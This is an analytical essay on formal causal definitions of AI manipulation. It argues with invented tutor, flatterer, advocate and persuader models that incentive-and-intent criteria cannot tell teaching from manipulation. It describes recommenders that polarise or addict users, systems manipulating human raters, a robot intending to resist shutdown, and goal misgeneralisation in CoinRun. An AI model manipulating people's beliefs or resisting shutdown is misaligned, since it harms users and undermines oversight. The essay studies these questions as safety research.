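# Teaching and honest persuasion as counterexamples to incentive-based definitions of manipulation

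## Incentives and intent in causal diagrams, and the definitions of manipulation built on them

In AI safety, manipulation usually means that an AI system influences a person's beliefs or choices in some objectionable way. Researchers trying to define it precisely often start with what the system stands to gain. On this approach, a system manipulates someone when it earns more reward by changing what that person believes or wants, and acts in order to bring about that change. This definition fits a social media feed that stirs people up to keep them clicking. But it also fits a good tutor whose pay depends on a student's test score, because the tutor gains by changing what the student believes and teaches in order to change it. It also fits an assistant that earns its reward by convincing someone of a true claim with honest arguments. Few people would call the tutor or the assistant a manipulator.

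Whether a formal definition can agree with that judgement depends on how it defines "gains by changing" and "in order to". Research on causal models of agents, much of it from Google DeepMind, Oxford and Imperial College London, defines both precisely.

### Causal influence diagrams and the models behind them

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses a content recommender as one of its two running examples. An algorithm chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinion, and both affect how often the user clicks. The algorithm maximises clicks. Its designers are happy for it to match posts to the user's interests, but do not want it to polarise the user to make clicks easier to predict.

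A causal influence diagram is a graph of such a situation, with arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It has a decision node for what the agent chooses (the posts), a utility node for what the agent is rewarded for (the clicks), and structure nodes for everything else (the opinion). The simplest version of the recommender has three arrows: from posts to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and from posts directly to clicks. An arrow into a decision node instead marks something the agent can observe before choosing.

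A structural causal influence model adds the quantities that the diagram leaves out. It gives every node except the decision a function that determines the node's value from its direct causes and a random term, and it specifies a probability distribution for the random terms. The agent supplies the decision node's function, which is called its policy. An optimal policy is any policy with the highest expected total reward. Once a policy is in place, the model is complete, and one can compute what would have happened if some part of it had been different.

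In an invented example, a political post draws 2 clicks by itself and leaves the user agitated, while an apolitical post draws 3 and leaves the user calm. An agitated user clicks 4 more times than a calm one. A political post therefore brings in 6 clicks in total and an apolitical post 3, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

### When an agent has an incentive to control something

Under an earlier definition, an agent has an incentive on any variable that it would benefit from setting at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this is too broad, because a chess program would have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to bring that about. The later notion, the instrumental control incentive, also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

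The definition needs one piece of notation. Write $X_d$ for the value that a variable $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the total reward when the agent carries on with its actual policy but $X$, and only $X$, behaves as though the decision had been $d$. Write $o$ for whatever the agent observes before it decides. In Definition 17 of Everitt and colleagues, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

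$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o, \pi^*\,] \neq \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o, \pi^*\,].$$

The formula does not specify which $d$ to use. Carey and colleagues state explicitly that one alternative decision is enough, in some situation with a non-zero chance of arising. In other words, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decision can change its expected reward through that variable.

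In the recommender example, let $d$ be the apolitical post. The algorithm still shows the political post, which draws its 2 clicks, but the user's opinion is what it would have been after the apolitical one. The user is calm and does not make the 4 extra clicks. The total changes from 6 to 2, so there is an incentive on the user's opinion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe the concept as capturing which variables an agent "wants" to influence (their quotation marks).

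Two features of the formula matter for what follows. It contains "not equal" where one might expect "greater than", so a difference of any size will do, in either direction. An agent can have an incentive on a variable even when its best policy happens to affect that variable in a way that costs it some reward. The formula also ignores side effects. If every optimal policy changes someone's mood but the mood has no bearing on reward, there is no incentive on the mood. (A companion notion, the response incentive, concerns the opposite direction, from changes in the world to the agent's decision.)

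When the functions and probabilities are unknown, as they often are, Theorem 18 in *Agent Incentives* gives a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. In the recommender, the clicks and the user's opinion after reading the posts both lie on such a path. The user's earlier opinion does not, because the choice of posts cannot affect it.

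A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. If the path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its numbers, and a designer can rely on this. If the path is present, the theorem guarantees only that some choice of numbers would produce the incentive. The proof chooses them by copying the value of the decision along the path to the reward and setting everything else to zero. A real recommender may have quite different numbers. Suppose that agitation adds no clicks. The graph is the same, but the apolitical post is now the better choice, with 3 clicks against 2, and the incentive on opinion is gone. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphs alone cannot show how strong one incentive is compared with another, and that somebody has to know the causal relations to draw the graph.

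The modeller also has some freedom in drawing the diagram. Carey (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole program as an agent pursuing reward over two time steps, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the modeller treats only the inner function that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on the future state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. The physical system is the same in both cases, which is a little unsettling for a person it influences, since the influence could be just as finely tuned to the system's objective under either description.

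### When an agent intends an outcome

An incentive is a feature of an agent's situation and does not establish why a particular agent acted as it did. Explaining that requires an account of intent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build such an account in three steps in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

The first step is to test whether an agent intended an outcome. It did if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to produce the outcome. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurance money were coming anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew it would burn.

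People often act for several reasons at once, and the simple test can then fail. A donor might give to charity to help others, to look good to friends and to get a tax deduction, when no one of these reasons would have been enough alone. Making just one of these outcomes certain may not remove the motive for giving. The second step therefore applies the test to a group of outcomes together and requires the group to be as small as possible. Without that requirement, the group could include the charity's newsletter, which the donor receives but does not care about, and the newsletter would count as part of the reason for giving.

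The third step deals with luck. Suppose the recommender earns reward for watch-time, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender would then earn the reward whatever it had shown. So the definition ties intent to particular outcomes of the random terms, which Ward and colleagues call settings, and again keeps only the settings the test needs.

Put together, this is their Definition 6. An agent follows policy $\pi$. It intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables $\mathbf{O}$ in a setting $\mathbf{e}$ if there is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $\mathbf{O}$, a set of settings for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ (with $\mathbf{e}$ among the settings for the variables in $\mathbf{O}$), and an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ that the agent could have followed, such that

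$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}|\mathbf{W}}\Big],$$

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would do. Here $\mathbf{W}$ collects the chosen settings. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the chosen settings, the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ kept the values that the actual policy would have given them. The comparison with a set of alternatives and the insistence on a smallest set both come from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Ward and colleagues mainly change the part about specific outcomes, because the older definition could credit an agent with intending things it had no power to affect, such as the user's falling asleep.

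With the invented numbers, if the user's opinion is held at "agitated" and the algorithm switches to the apolitical post, that post gets 3 clicks on its merits and 4 more from the agitation. The total of 7 is more than the 6 the algorithm gets from political posts. The algorithm would do better with the apolitical post if the agitation were coming anyway, so it intentionally causes the agitation.

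If a political post instead draws 6 clicks on its merits and agitation adds only 1, political posts bring in 7 clicks and apolitical posts still bring in 3. Removing the agitation would reduce clicks by one, so the instrumental control incentive remains. But if the agitation were guaranteed whichever post was shown, an apolitical post would bring in 4 clicks, still fewer than 7. The algorithm therefore shows political posts for their content, and under Definition 6 it does not intentionally cause the agitation. The graph and the incentive are the same as before, but the agitation is no longer intended. According to Carey, any non-zero change in reward is enough for an incentive, whereas intent requires a change large enough to close the gap between the policy the agent chose and the one it rejected.

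Incentives also depend on a model of the world as it is, whereas intent depends on the agent's own model of the world. For example, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intentionally kill his uncle, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else.

Even so, a diagram alone can't distinguish incentive from intent. Theorem 10 of Ward and colleagues states that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome of some variable, then a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to reward. Theorem 11 is the converse, with the same limitation as before. For any graph with such a path, there are some functions, probabilities and policy under which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of the variable. So someone who has only the diagram can rule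 out both incentive and intent if there is no such path, but can't establish either if there is one.

The definition covers means as well as ends. Under it, a robot that sets out to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it could skip any of these steps that was already taken care of. Ward and colleagues want the definition to include means because dangerous goals in AI systems may well be instrumental. The definition therefore counts changing a person's mind as intended whenever that is a necessary step towards the reward, however benign the change.

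A real AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of Definition 6. If the system acts differently when an observer makes some outcome certain, that outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every such change and only departs from its alternative policy for strictly more reward. No existing language model meets these conditions exactly, but they still try the test on GPT-4. When they gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", it dropped hints about long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said the word, but kept going if the user said "apple".

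In another trial, a user thought they were having a heart attack and wondered whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to get emergency help at once and not treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, barring an allergy. By the behavioural test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get the user to seek medical help. It would be strange to object to this, even though it intentionally changes what a person does.

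The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating, or that the extra sentence may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A change in behaviour is evidence about intent only if the observer's model of the situation matches the system's.

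### From incentive and intent to manipulation

The simplest way to define manipulation using these concepts is to equate it with the incentive. Everitt and colleagues come close to this in passing, when they consider how to maximise clicks without manipulating the user's opinions and add in brackets "i.e. without an instrumental control incentive on influenced user opinions". In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) take a similar approach to systems that learn from human approval. They worry that a badly specified training process gives the system an incentive to manipulate people into rating it more highly, and they propose using causal influence diagrams to detect such incentives.

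Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are more cautious. They review how other fields use the word and find that notions of manipulation vary along four axes:

- incentives, meaning whether the system gains by changing the person, for which they draw on the instrumental control incentive
- intent, meaning whether it acts so as to bring the change about
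- covertness, meaning how far the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them
- harm, meaning whether the change leaves the person worse off, which takes a value judgement

One abstract of the paper defines manipulation using the first three axes. Under that definition, a system is manipulative if it behaves as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, and does so intentionally and covertly. The definition does not include harm. The version published at the EAAMO conference in autumn 2023 keeps the four axes but does not propose a definition, so the three-part definition can't be treated as the settled view of Carroll and colleagues. It is still the clearest example of how the axes might be combined, and its "as if" has had some influence. Ward and colleagues quote the phrase, complain that its meaning is not precisely clear, and offer their behavioural test as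 a way to make it precise.

In this scheme, the causal diagrams define incentives and intent, but not covertness or harm. Without those last two conditions, influence counts as manipulative whenever the agent has an incentive to change the person and intentionally acts on it. The tutor and the honest assistant are counterexamples to this incentive-based criterion, and to any longer definition whose extra conditions they also meet.

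Carroll and colleagues themselves hold that incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Incentives might not be necessary because a recommender can shift people's preferences without gaining anything from the shift. Carey mentions that the most persuasive videos may be the ones a user would have clicked on anyway, which would make the change in preferences a by-product. A language model could likewise learn pressure tactics from the sales copy in its training data and repeat them even when no reward depends on it.

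An incentive to change someone is not sufficient for manipulation, for at least two reasons. First, a system may have the incentive and never learn to act on it, a problem that adding intent to the criterion solves. Second, the person may want to be changed, which is harder to account for. The paper also includes an example of this, a tutor that sets maths exercises. Anyone would hope that the tutor has an incentive to change the student, and an intent to do so is no more worrying.

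An example in *The Reasons that Agents Act* shows that a helpful policy and a manipulative one can have the same incentive and the same intent. A user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference, and the recommender earns 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Two policies are optimal: always match the preference, or always show addictive content. Ward and colleagues label the first "helpful" and the second "manipulative", and these labels seem right. Yet both policies earn 1 every time, in the same model, with the same incentive to get the user to watch. Both also intentionally cause the user to watch, because if the user were certain to watch anyway, showing the wrong genre would have earned just as much. The policies earn different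 rewards only if the user is changed. With a user whom addictive content does not tempt, the helpful policy still earns 1 and the manipulative policy earns 0. This difference comes from how the content affects the user, which is not part of the definition of either incentive or intent.

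## A tutor and an honest advocate modelled beside a manipulator

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* uses a maths tutor to argue against treating all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Some researchers had suggested this approach because deciding which changes to a person are harmful takes a value judgement, which quickly becomes political when the changes are to beliefs and preferences. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are valuable because they do. A system that learns which order of maths exercises works best has, by design, an incentive to "manipulate students' beliefs" (the quotation marks are theirs), and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

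Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) describe such a system in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*. They used it in an online linear algebra course with over 1,000 learners. Its reward rose with learning gains on a later test and fell with the number of materials it assigned.

Carroll and colleagues make the point in a sentence or two, without numbers. With a small invented model, we can check whether a tutor meets the exact definitions of incentive and intent, and for which students.

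### Ten students and one lesson

A tutor is about to meet one of ten students, each equally likely, and doesn't know which. The tutor can give a lesson on adding fractions or do nothing. Students 1 to 4 already have the right idea and will answer the test question correctly either way. Students 5 to 8 have the wrong idea, but the lesson will correct it. Students 9 and 10 will answer incorrectly either way. The tutor's only reward is 1 if the student answers correctly and 0 if not.

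The causal influence diagram is a chain of three nodes in which the lesson affects the student's belief and the belief determines the score. The random term represents which student turns up. If the tutor teaches, eight students in ten answer correctly, so the expected reward is 0.8. If the tutor does nothing, it is 0.4, so teaching is the only optimal policy.

To test for an instrumental control incentive, keep the lesson but give the student the belief they would have had without it. Write $B$ for the belief. Then

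$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \text{teach}\,] = 0.8, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{B_{\text{nothing}}} \mid \text{teach}\,] = 0.4.$$

The two differ, so the tutor has an incentive to influence the student's belief. Everitt and colleagues note that causal statistics already called this kind of comparison the natural indirect effect, which is the part of a decision's effect that passes through one particular variable. Here the whole effect passes through the student's belief, so a lesson that left the belief unchanged would be worth nothing to the tutor.

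To test for intent, suppose the student were certain to end up with whatever belief the lesson would have produced. Doing nothing would then earn the tutor 0.8, as much as teaching. But the definition counts only the smallest set of cases in which the belief has to be certain for the two to be equal. Students 1 to 4, 9 and 10 can be left out because the lesson makes no difference to them. For each of students 5 to 8, making the correct belief certain adds 0.1 to what the tutor would earn by doing nothing. Making it certain for three of them brings the total only to 0.7, so the tutor would still rather teach. Making it certain for all four brings the total to 0.8. The tutor therefore intentionally causes the correct beliefs of students 5, 6, 7 and 8, and no others.

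This seems to be the right answer for every student. The tutor gets no credit for the four who already knew the material, and it does not intend the last two to fail, even though they failed after it taught them. Ward and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, but the patient dies anyway. The robot did not intend the death, since it would have had no reason to withhold surgery if the patient were going to die either way.

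So the definition of intent works well, but the tutor still satisfies both halves of the incentive-based criterion. Under that criterion, the tutor manipulates the four of its ten students who learned something.

### The same numbers with a flatterer

The same variables can also describe a sales assistant, human or chatbot, who is about to meet a customer. The customer is equally likely to be any of ten people, and the assistant can flatter them or keep quiet. Four of the ten already believe that a face cream works and will buy it anyway. Another four will come to believe it if the assistant flatters them, because they enjoy the compliments and warm to whatever the assistant is selling. The last two won't believe it either way. The assistant earns 1 for each purchase.

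Flattery has an expected reward of 0.8 and silence 0.4. If the assistant flatters the customer but the customer believes what they would have believed without it, the expected reward falls to 0.4, so the assistant has an incentive to influence the belief. If the belief were guaranteed in the four cases where flattery changes it, silence would also earn 0.8, so the assistant intentionally causes the belief in those cases. The calculation is the same as the tutor's, with "flatter" in place of "teach".

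Yet most people would say that the assistant, the tutor's counterpart in this comparison, is manipulating those four customers. It compliments them because they have a weakness for compliments, which have no bearing on whether a face cream works.

A real flatterer would probably have different numbers from a real tutor, but nothing about flattery fixes those numbers. Someone could choose a threshold that counts a feeble flatterer as a manipulator but not a very effective tutor, or the reverse, and the next flatterer might be more effective. The size of the effect on reward measures how much the tutor or flatterer gains from the influence, and either of them can gain a lot or a little.

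### The advocate and the persuader

An argument can be modelled in the same way. The advocate is an assistant that gets a reward of 1 if the person it is talking to ends up believing, correctly, that antibiotics do not cure colds. It can explain that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act on bacteria, or it can stay silent. The manipulator gets a reward of 1 if the person ends up believing that antibiotics do cure colds, and it tells frightening stories about people who went without them. In both cases, suppose that four people in ten hold the rewarded belief beforehand and eight in ten hold it afterwards. The expected rewards are again 0.8 for speaking and 0.4 for staying silent, and each assistant again has an incentive on the belief and intentionally causes it in four cases in ten.

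| Case | Decision | Belief that matters | Earns 1 for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Teach or do nothing | How to add fractions | A correct answer |
| Flatterer | Flatter or keep quiet | That a face cream works | A purchase |
| Advocate | Explain or stay silent | That antibiotics do not cure colds | The belief itself |
| Persuader | Frighten or stay silent | That antibiotics do cure colds | The belief itself |

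(In the last two rows the belief produces the reward directly, but one can still draw the reward as a separate node that copies the belief, so the diagram has the same three nodes as before.)

The definition of intent also works when an argument backfires. Suppose the advocate's explanation wins over five people but irritates one of the four who agreed at the start, and that person changes their mind. Eight people then believe the claim at the end. Making any one of the five converts certain to believe would add 0.1 to what the advocate would earn by staying silent, and doing so for any four would bring it to 0.8. Every convert belongs to at least one such group of four, so the advocate intentionally causes all five new beliefs. The irritated person belongs to none, because making their disbelief certain would only reduce what the advocate would earn by staying silent, so the advocate loses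 them unintentionally. The same is true of the persuader if one of its listeners reacts against the scare stories.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes how experts often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Manipulation influences someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. By that standard, the advocate uses rational persuasion and the persuader does not. But the standard depends on awareness, honesty, the quality of the argument and the person's endorsement. The three-node model has no variable for any of these and records only whether the person holds the belief at the end.

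### Why any test of this kind must treat the two alike

These cases are examples of a more general argument. Two structural causal influence models match if their nodes can be paired, decision with decision and reward with reward, so that the arrows correspond. The values of each pair of nodes must also pair off so that the functions, probabilities and amounts of reward agree. Any expected reward calculated in one model then equals the corresponding expected reward in the other. This includes counterfactual expected rewards, such as the expected reward if the belief had stayed as it was.

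A test for manipulation that depends only on the graph, the functions, the probabilities and the agent's policy gives the same result for any two agents whose models and policies match. The definitions of incentive and intent are both tests of this kind, and so is a combination of them or a stricter version of either. If the tutor and the flatterer match in this way and only one of them is a manipulator, no such test classifies both correctly.

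The incentive-based criterion relies on one label, since someone has to mark which node is the person's belief. But all four models have such a node in the same place, so the label doesn't help tell them apart.

People who study causation had run into the same difficulty earlier, while trying to define what it is for one particular event to cause another. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call it the problem of isomorphism. In one of their stories, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to start a fire. In another, an assassin has a change of heart and leaves the poison out of a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Using 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are

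$$\text{fire} = \max(\text{lightning}, \text{match}), \qquad \text{survival} = \max(\text{no poison}, \text{antidote}).$$

These are the same equation, and in both stories every variable equals 1. It seems reasonable to call the match a cause of the fire, but most people would not call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because there was no poison for it to act on. A definition that depends only on the equations has to give the match and the antidote the same status.

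Halpern and Hitchcock respond by supplementing the equations with a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. The antidote makes a difference only in a situation where the assassin adds the poison. If that situation ranks as less normal than what actually happened, the definition can exclude it. The equations don't determine the ranking, so two people who agree on every equation may still rank the situations differently and disagree about the cause.

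Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain that "normal" can refer to what is statistically common, to social convention or to moral obligation, among other things. Flattery is common enough in shops that the statistical reading won't separate the flatterer from the tutor, and it may also be normal by the conventions of selling. A moral ranking would separate them, but whoever supplied it would already have decided that flattery is a worse way than teaching to change someone's mind, which is much of what a definition of manipulation was supposed to explain.

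Research on teaching offers a second precedent. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe a field that studies how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples so that a learner arrives at it. In its general form the teacher's problem is

$$\min_{D,\hat{\theta}}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat{\theta}) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\theta} = \text{MachineLearning}(D).$$

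Here $D$ is the set of examples and $\hat{\theta}$ is what the learner concludes from them. The teaching risk measures how far that conclusion is from what the teacher wanted, and $\eta$ sets the weight given to the cost of the examples. One application is a computer tutor that picks rock samples so that geology students will score well on classifying rocks. Another is an attack on a spam filter that keeps learning from the mail it receives. The attacker sends it specially designed emails until it lets certain spam through. Zhu and colleagues call the attacker the teacher and the victim "the unsuspecting student".

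The tutor and the attacker solve the same kind of problem with different inputs. The tutor might try to limit the number of samples or the effort of absorbing them, while the attacker tries to keep the change to the data small, because a subtle change is harder to detect. The linear algebra scheduler's reward, which includes a penalty for assigning more material, has the same general form as the tutor's objective. Zhu and colleagues list "friend or foe" as one of the ways teaching problems differ, but they classify applications as one or the other by what the teacher is trying to achieve, and no term in the formula represents that distinction.

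They also distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every example correctly, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label. This extra constraint could separate two otherwise matching cases, but it doesn't always match the distinction between friend and foe. Suppose a learner is estimating the slope of a line through the origin, using a standard method that pulls estimates towards zero. The true slope is 1. If the teacher shows the correct point, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, a moderate pull gives the learner a slope of ½. A well-meaning teacher who knows the learner's method, and has only that one example to use, will falsely claim that $y$ is 2 so that the learner arrives at the true slope.

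Adding detail to the diagram does not automatically help either. One could add a node between the lesson and the belief for whether the student follows the explanation, and a node between the flattery and the belief for whether the customer warms to the assistant. Each model would then have four nodes in a row, and the two would still match. An added variable helps only if it behaves differently in the two cases. For example, the flatterer's model could include whether the cream works, and the tutor's could include which method for adding fractions is correct. Flattery might sell a useless cream just as well as a good one, whereas a competent tutor would have taught a different method if that one had been correct.

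The other option is to ask a counterfactual question that we can't answer with the original model, such as whether the customer would still believe in the cream after finding out why the assistant had been so nice. To answer it, we have to add a function that describes how an informed customer reacts. New questions about the old variables and functions won't help, because they will have matching answers in matching models.

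### Two policies that earn the same

The comparisons so far used a separate model for the manipulator. In Ward and colleagues' recommender example, matching the user's taste and showing addictive content are both optimal policies in the same model. Training on watch-time alone gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

The tie also depends on the recommender always inferring the user's taste correctly, as it does in the original example. If it guesses wrong one time in ten, matching earns 0.9 on average, while addictive content still earns 1 because it works on everybody. The manipulative policy is then the only optimal one, and the recommender would have to give up reward to stay helpful.

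The relabelling argument doesn't settle this case, because the two policies are not copies of each other. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if changing that variable would sometimes change the decision. The matching policy responds to the user's taste and the addictive policy does not. We can therefore tell them apart, without adding a variable, by asking what the recommender would have shown the same user if their taste had been different. There is still no response incentive on the user's taste, because one of the optimal policies ignores it.

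However, this would be a poor general test for manipulation. The tutor in the ten-student model gives everyone the same lesson regardless of what the student is like, while a con artist may study a victim's hopes for weeks and respond to every detail. Paying attention to what a person is like can help someone serve them or find their weaknesses. Ward and colleagues ask a different question when they consider a user whom addictive content does not tempt, and that question requires a new function for how the user reacts.

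### Whether the tutor intends only the score

A defender of the incentive-based criterion might deny that the tutor intends to change anyone's beliefs. They could argue that the tutor's goal is the score, and that the change in belief only happens along the way.

In the ten-student model, the tutor intends the score because doing nothing would earn 0.8 if the correct answers of students 5 to 8 were guaranteed. Doing nothing would also earn 0.8 if their beliefs were guaranteed instead, so the tutor intends those beliefs too. The definition covers means as well as ends, a principle Ward and colleagues take from the AI researcher Hal Ashton, who calls it means-end consistency.

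Suppose the lesson also makes students fond of the tutor, a side effect that has no influence on their test scores. If that fondness were guaranteed, the reward for doing nothing would still be 0.4, so the tutor would still have a reason to teach. The tutor therefore does not intend the fondness, however reliably its lessons produce it. It does intend the students' belief, because the lesson affects the score only through that belief.

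We could drop the principle and hold that agents intend only their final goals. The tutor would then not count as a manipulator, but neither would the flatterer, who wants the purchase, or a social media feed that agitates its users to get clicks. In the cases that worry people most, changing the person is a means to something else, so a criterion that ignores means would miss nearly all of them.

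A less obvious version of the same move is to leave the belief out of the diagram. If an arrow runs straight from the lesson to the score, the diagram contains no belief that the tutor could have an incentive to influence. Halpern and Hitchcock accept in their 2011 paper that the choice of variables is partly subjective and can change which events count as causes. But they hold that modellers must be able to justify the choice, much as a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes has to defend the model behind that claim. Omitting the belief seems hard to justify when the model is meant to judge how an agent affects what people believe. Allowing the omission for the tutor would also allow it for the flatterer.

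### Tutors with other motives

Real tutors rarely work for test scores alone. Many like their students or care about the subject, and these motives may be why teaching seems so innocent.

The definitions can represent such motives if the tutor gets a reward of 0.5 whenever the student ends up understanding fractions, in addition to the 1 for a correct answer. Teaching then earns 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and doing nothing earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the tutor could do nothing and still get as much reward for correct answers as teaching brings, doing nothing would earn 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and the tutor would still prefer to teach. If the same were true only of the reward for understanding, doing nothing would earn 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Doing nothing matches the 1.2 from teaching only if it brings both rewards in full, so the tutor teaches for the two reasons together, like the donor to charity.

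Even with the extra motive, the kind tutor has an incentive on the belief and intentionally causes it, just as the mercenary one does. If the correct beliefs of students 5 to 8 were certain, the score and the satisfaction would both follow, and doing nothing would earn 1.2. The kind tutor has a larger stake in changing the student's mind, since it gains 0.6 by doing so instead of 0.4.

In the running case, the tutor is stipulated to earn reward only for the score. A second source of reward would make the tutor's model different from the flatterer's, and one could try to build a definition on that difference. The stipulation is fair because a single possible case that meets the criterion without being manipulation is enough to refute it as a definition, and such a case is easy to imagine. Suppose an exam coach finds his students tedious and turns up only for the bonus. If he explains fractions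 correctly and his students come to understand them, he has not manipulated anyone. He might well behave worse if the bonus depended on something else, and a parent could reasonably keep an eye on him for that reason, but what he would do under another arrangement doesn't make his current teaching manipulative.

For a trained AI system, the stipulation fixes the training reward, but the system may end up pursuing something else. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, it still carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did change course for it.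 A tutor trained on test scores could likewise have learned some other goal that coincided with good scores in training. The ten-student model assumes that the tutor teaches for the sake of the score, but for a particular system this has to be established by experiment.

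## The case for removing every incentive to change people's minds

One could accept that the incentive-based criterion is right about the tutor. On this view, designers should never reward a machine for changing what a student believes, even if the resulting lessons are good. They should train the tutor on some other reward.

### Who holds this view

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites two papers for the proposal that all intentional influence is manipulative, but that description largely fits only one of them.

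Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study news and social media recommenders that learn by trial and error which recommendations bring the most reward over time. They call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences, opinions or interests, and some change to them would raise its expected reward. They say the recommender "exploits" user tampering if it sometimes makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's preferences.

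Neither definition includes a condition about harm or truth. One of their examples is a recommender that shows posts about a singer to people with no interest in the singer, because some of them will become fans and fans click a lot. Becoming a fan is about as harmless as a preference change can be, but causing it this way still counts as tampering.

The definitions cover only media recommenders, but one can apply the second to the ten-student model. If lessons had no effect on beliefs, teaching would earn the tutor 0.4, the same as doing nothing. With even a tiny penalty for each lesson, training would then produce a tutor that never taught. The real tutor does teach, so by this definition it exploits its students.

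Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, take a milder position. They study changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as changes in who uses a news site or in what those people like. They stress that such changes are not inherently bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake. In a footnote they add that they do not want to prevent people's preferences from changing naturally, for instance in response to good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues' reading of the paper is a little odd, since David Krueger co-wrote both.

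### Why a designer might not try to sort good changes from bad

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive for a behaviour and prohibiting it. The strongest version of the view relies on this distinction. An assistant that gains nothing from changing people's minds can still explain that antibiotics do not cure colds, and its listeners may still change their minds.

The advocate, by contrast, earns the same reward for the belief however it brings the belief about. Suppose its honest explanation would convince eight people in ten, but a frightening story would convince nine. The story earns 0.9 and the explanation 0.8, so the optimal policy is to tell the story, even though the claim is true and could be explained honestly.

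Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable in real settings to assign a suitable reward to every possible way of changing someone's mind. They think learning such rewards from human feedback is promising, but a system can also improve its feedback by making the people who give it easier to satisfy. They therefore propose managing incentives as well, which lets a designer discourage a whole class of strategies without foreseeing each one.

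The match between the tutor and the flatterer adds to this case. If a designer can't tell from the model whether training will produce a tutor or a flatterer, it may be reasonable to do without both. Human teachers can give the lessons the tutor would have given, whereas a flatterer might talk to millions of people before anyone noticed. This argument rests on caution, so someone can accept it and still agree that the tutor manipulates nobody.

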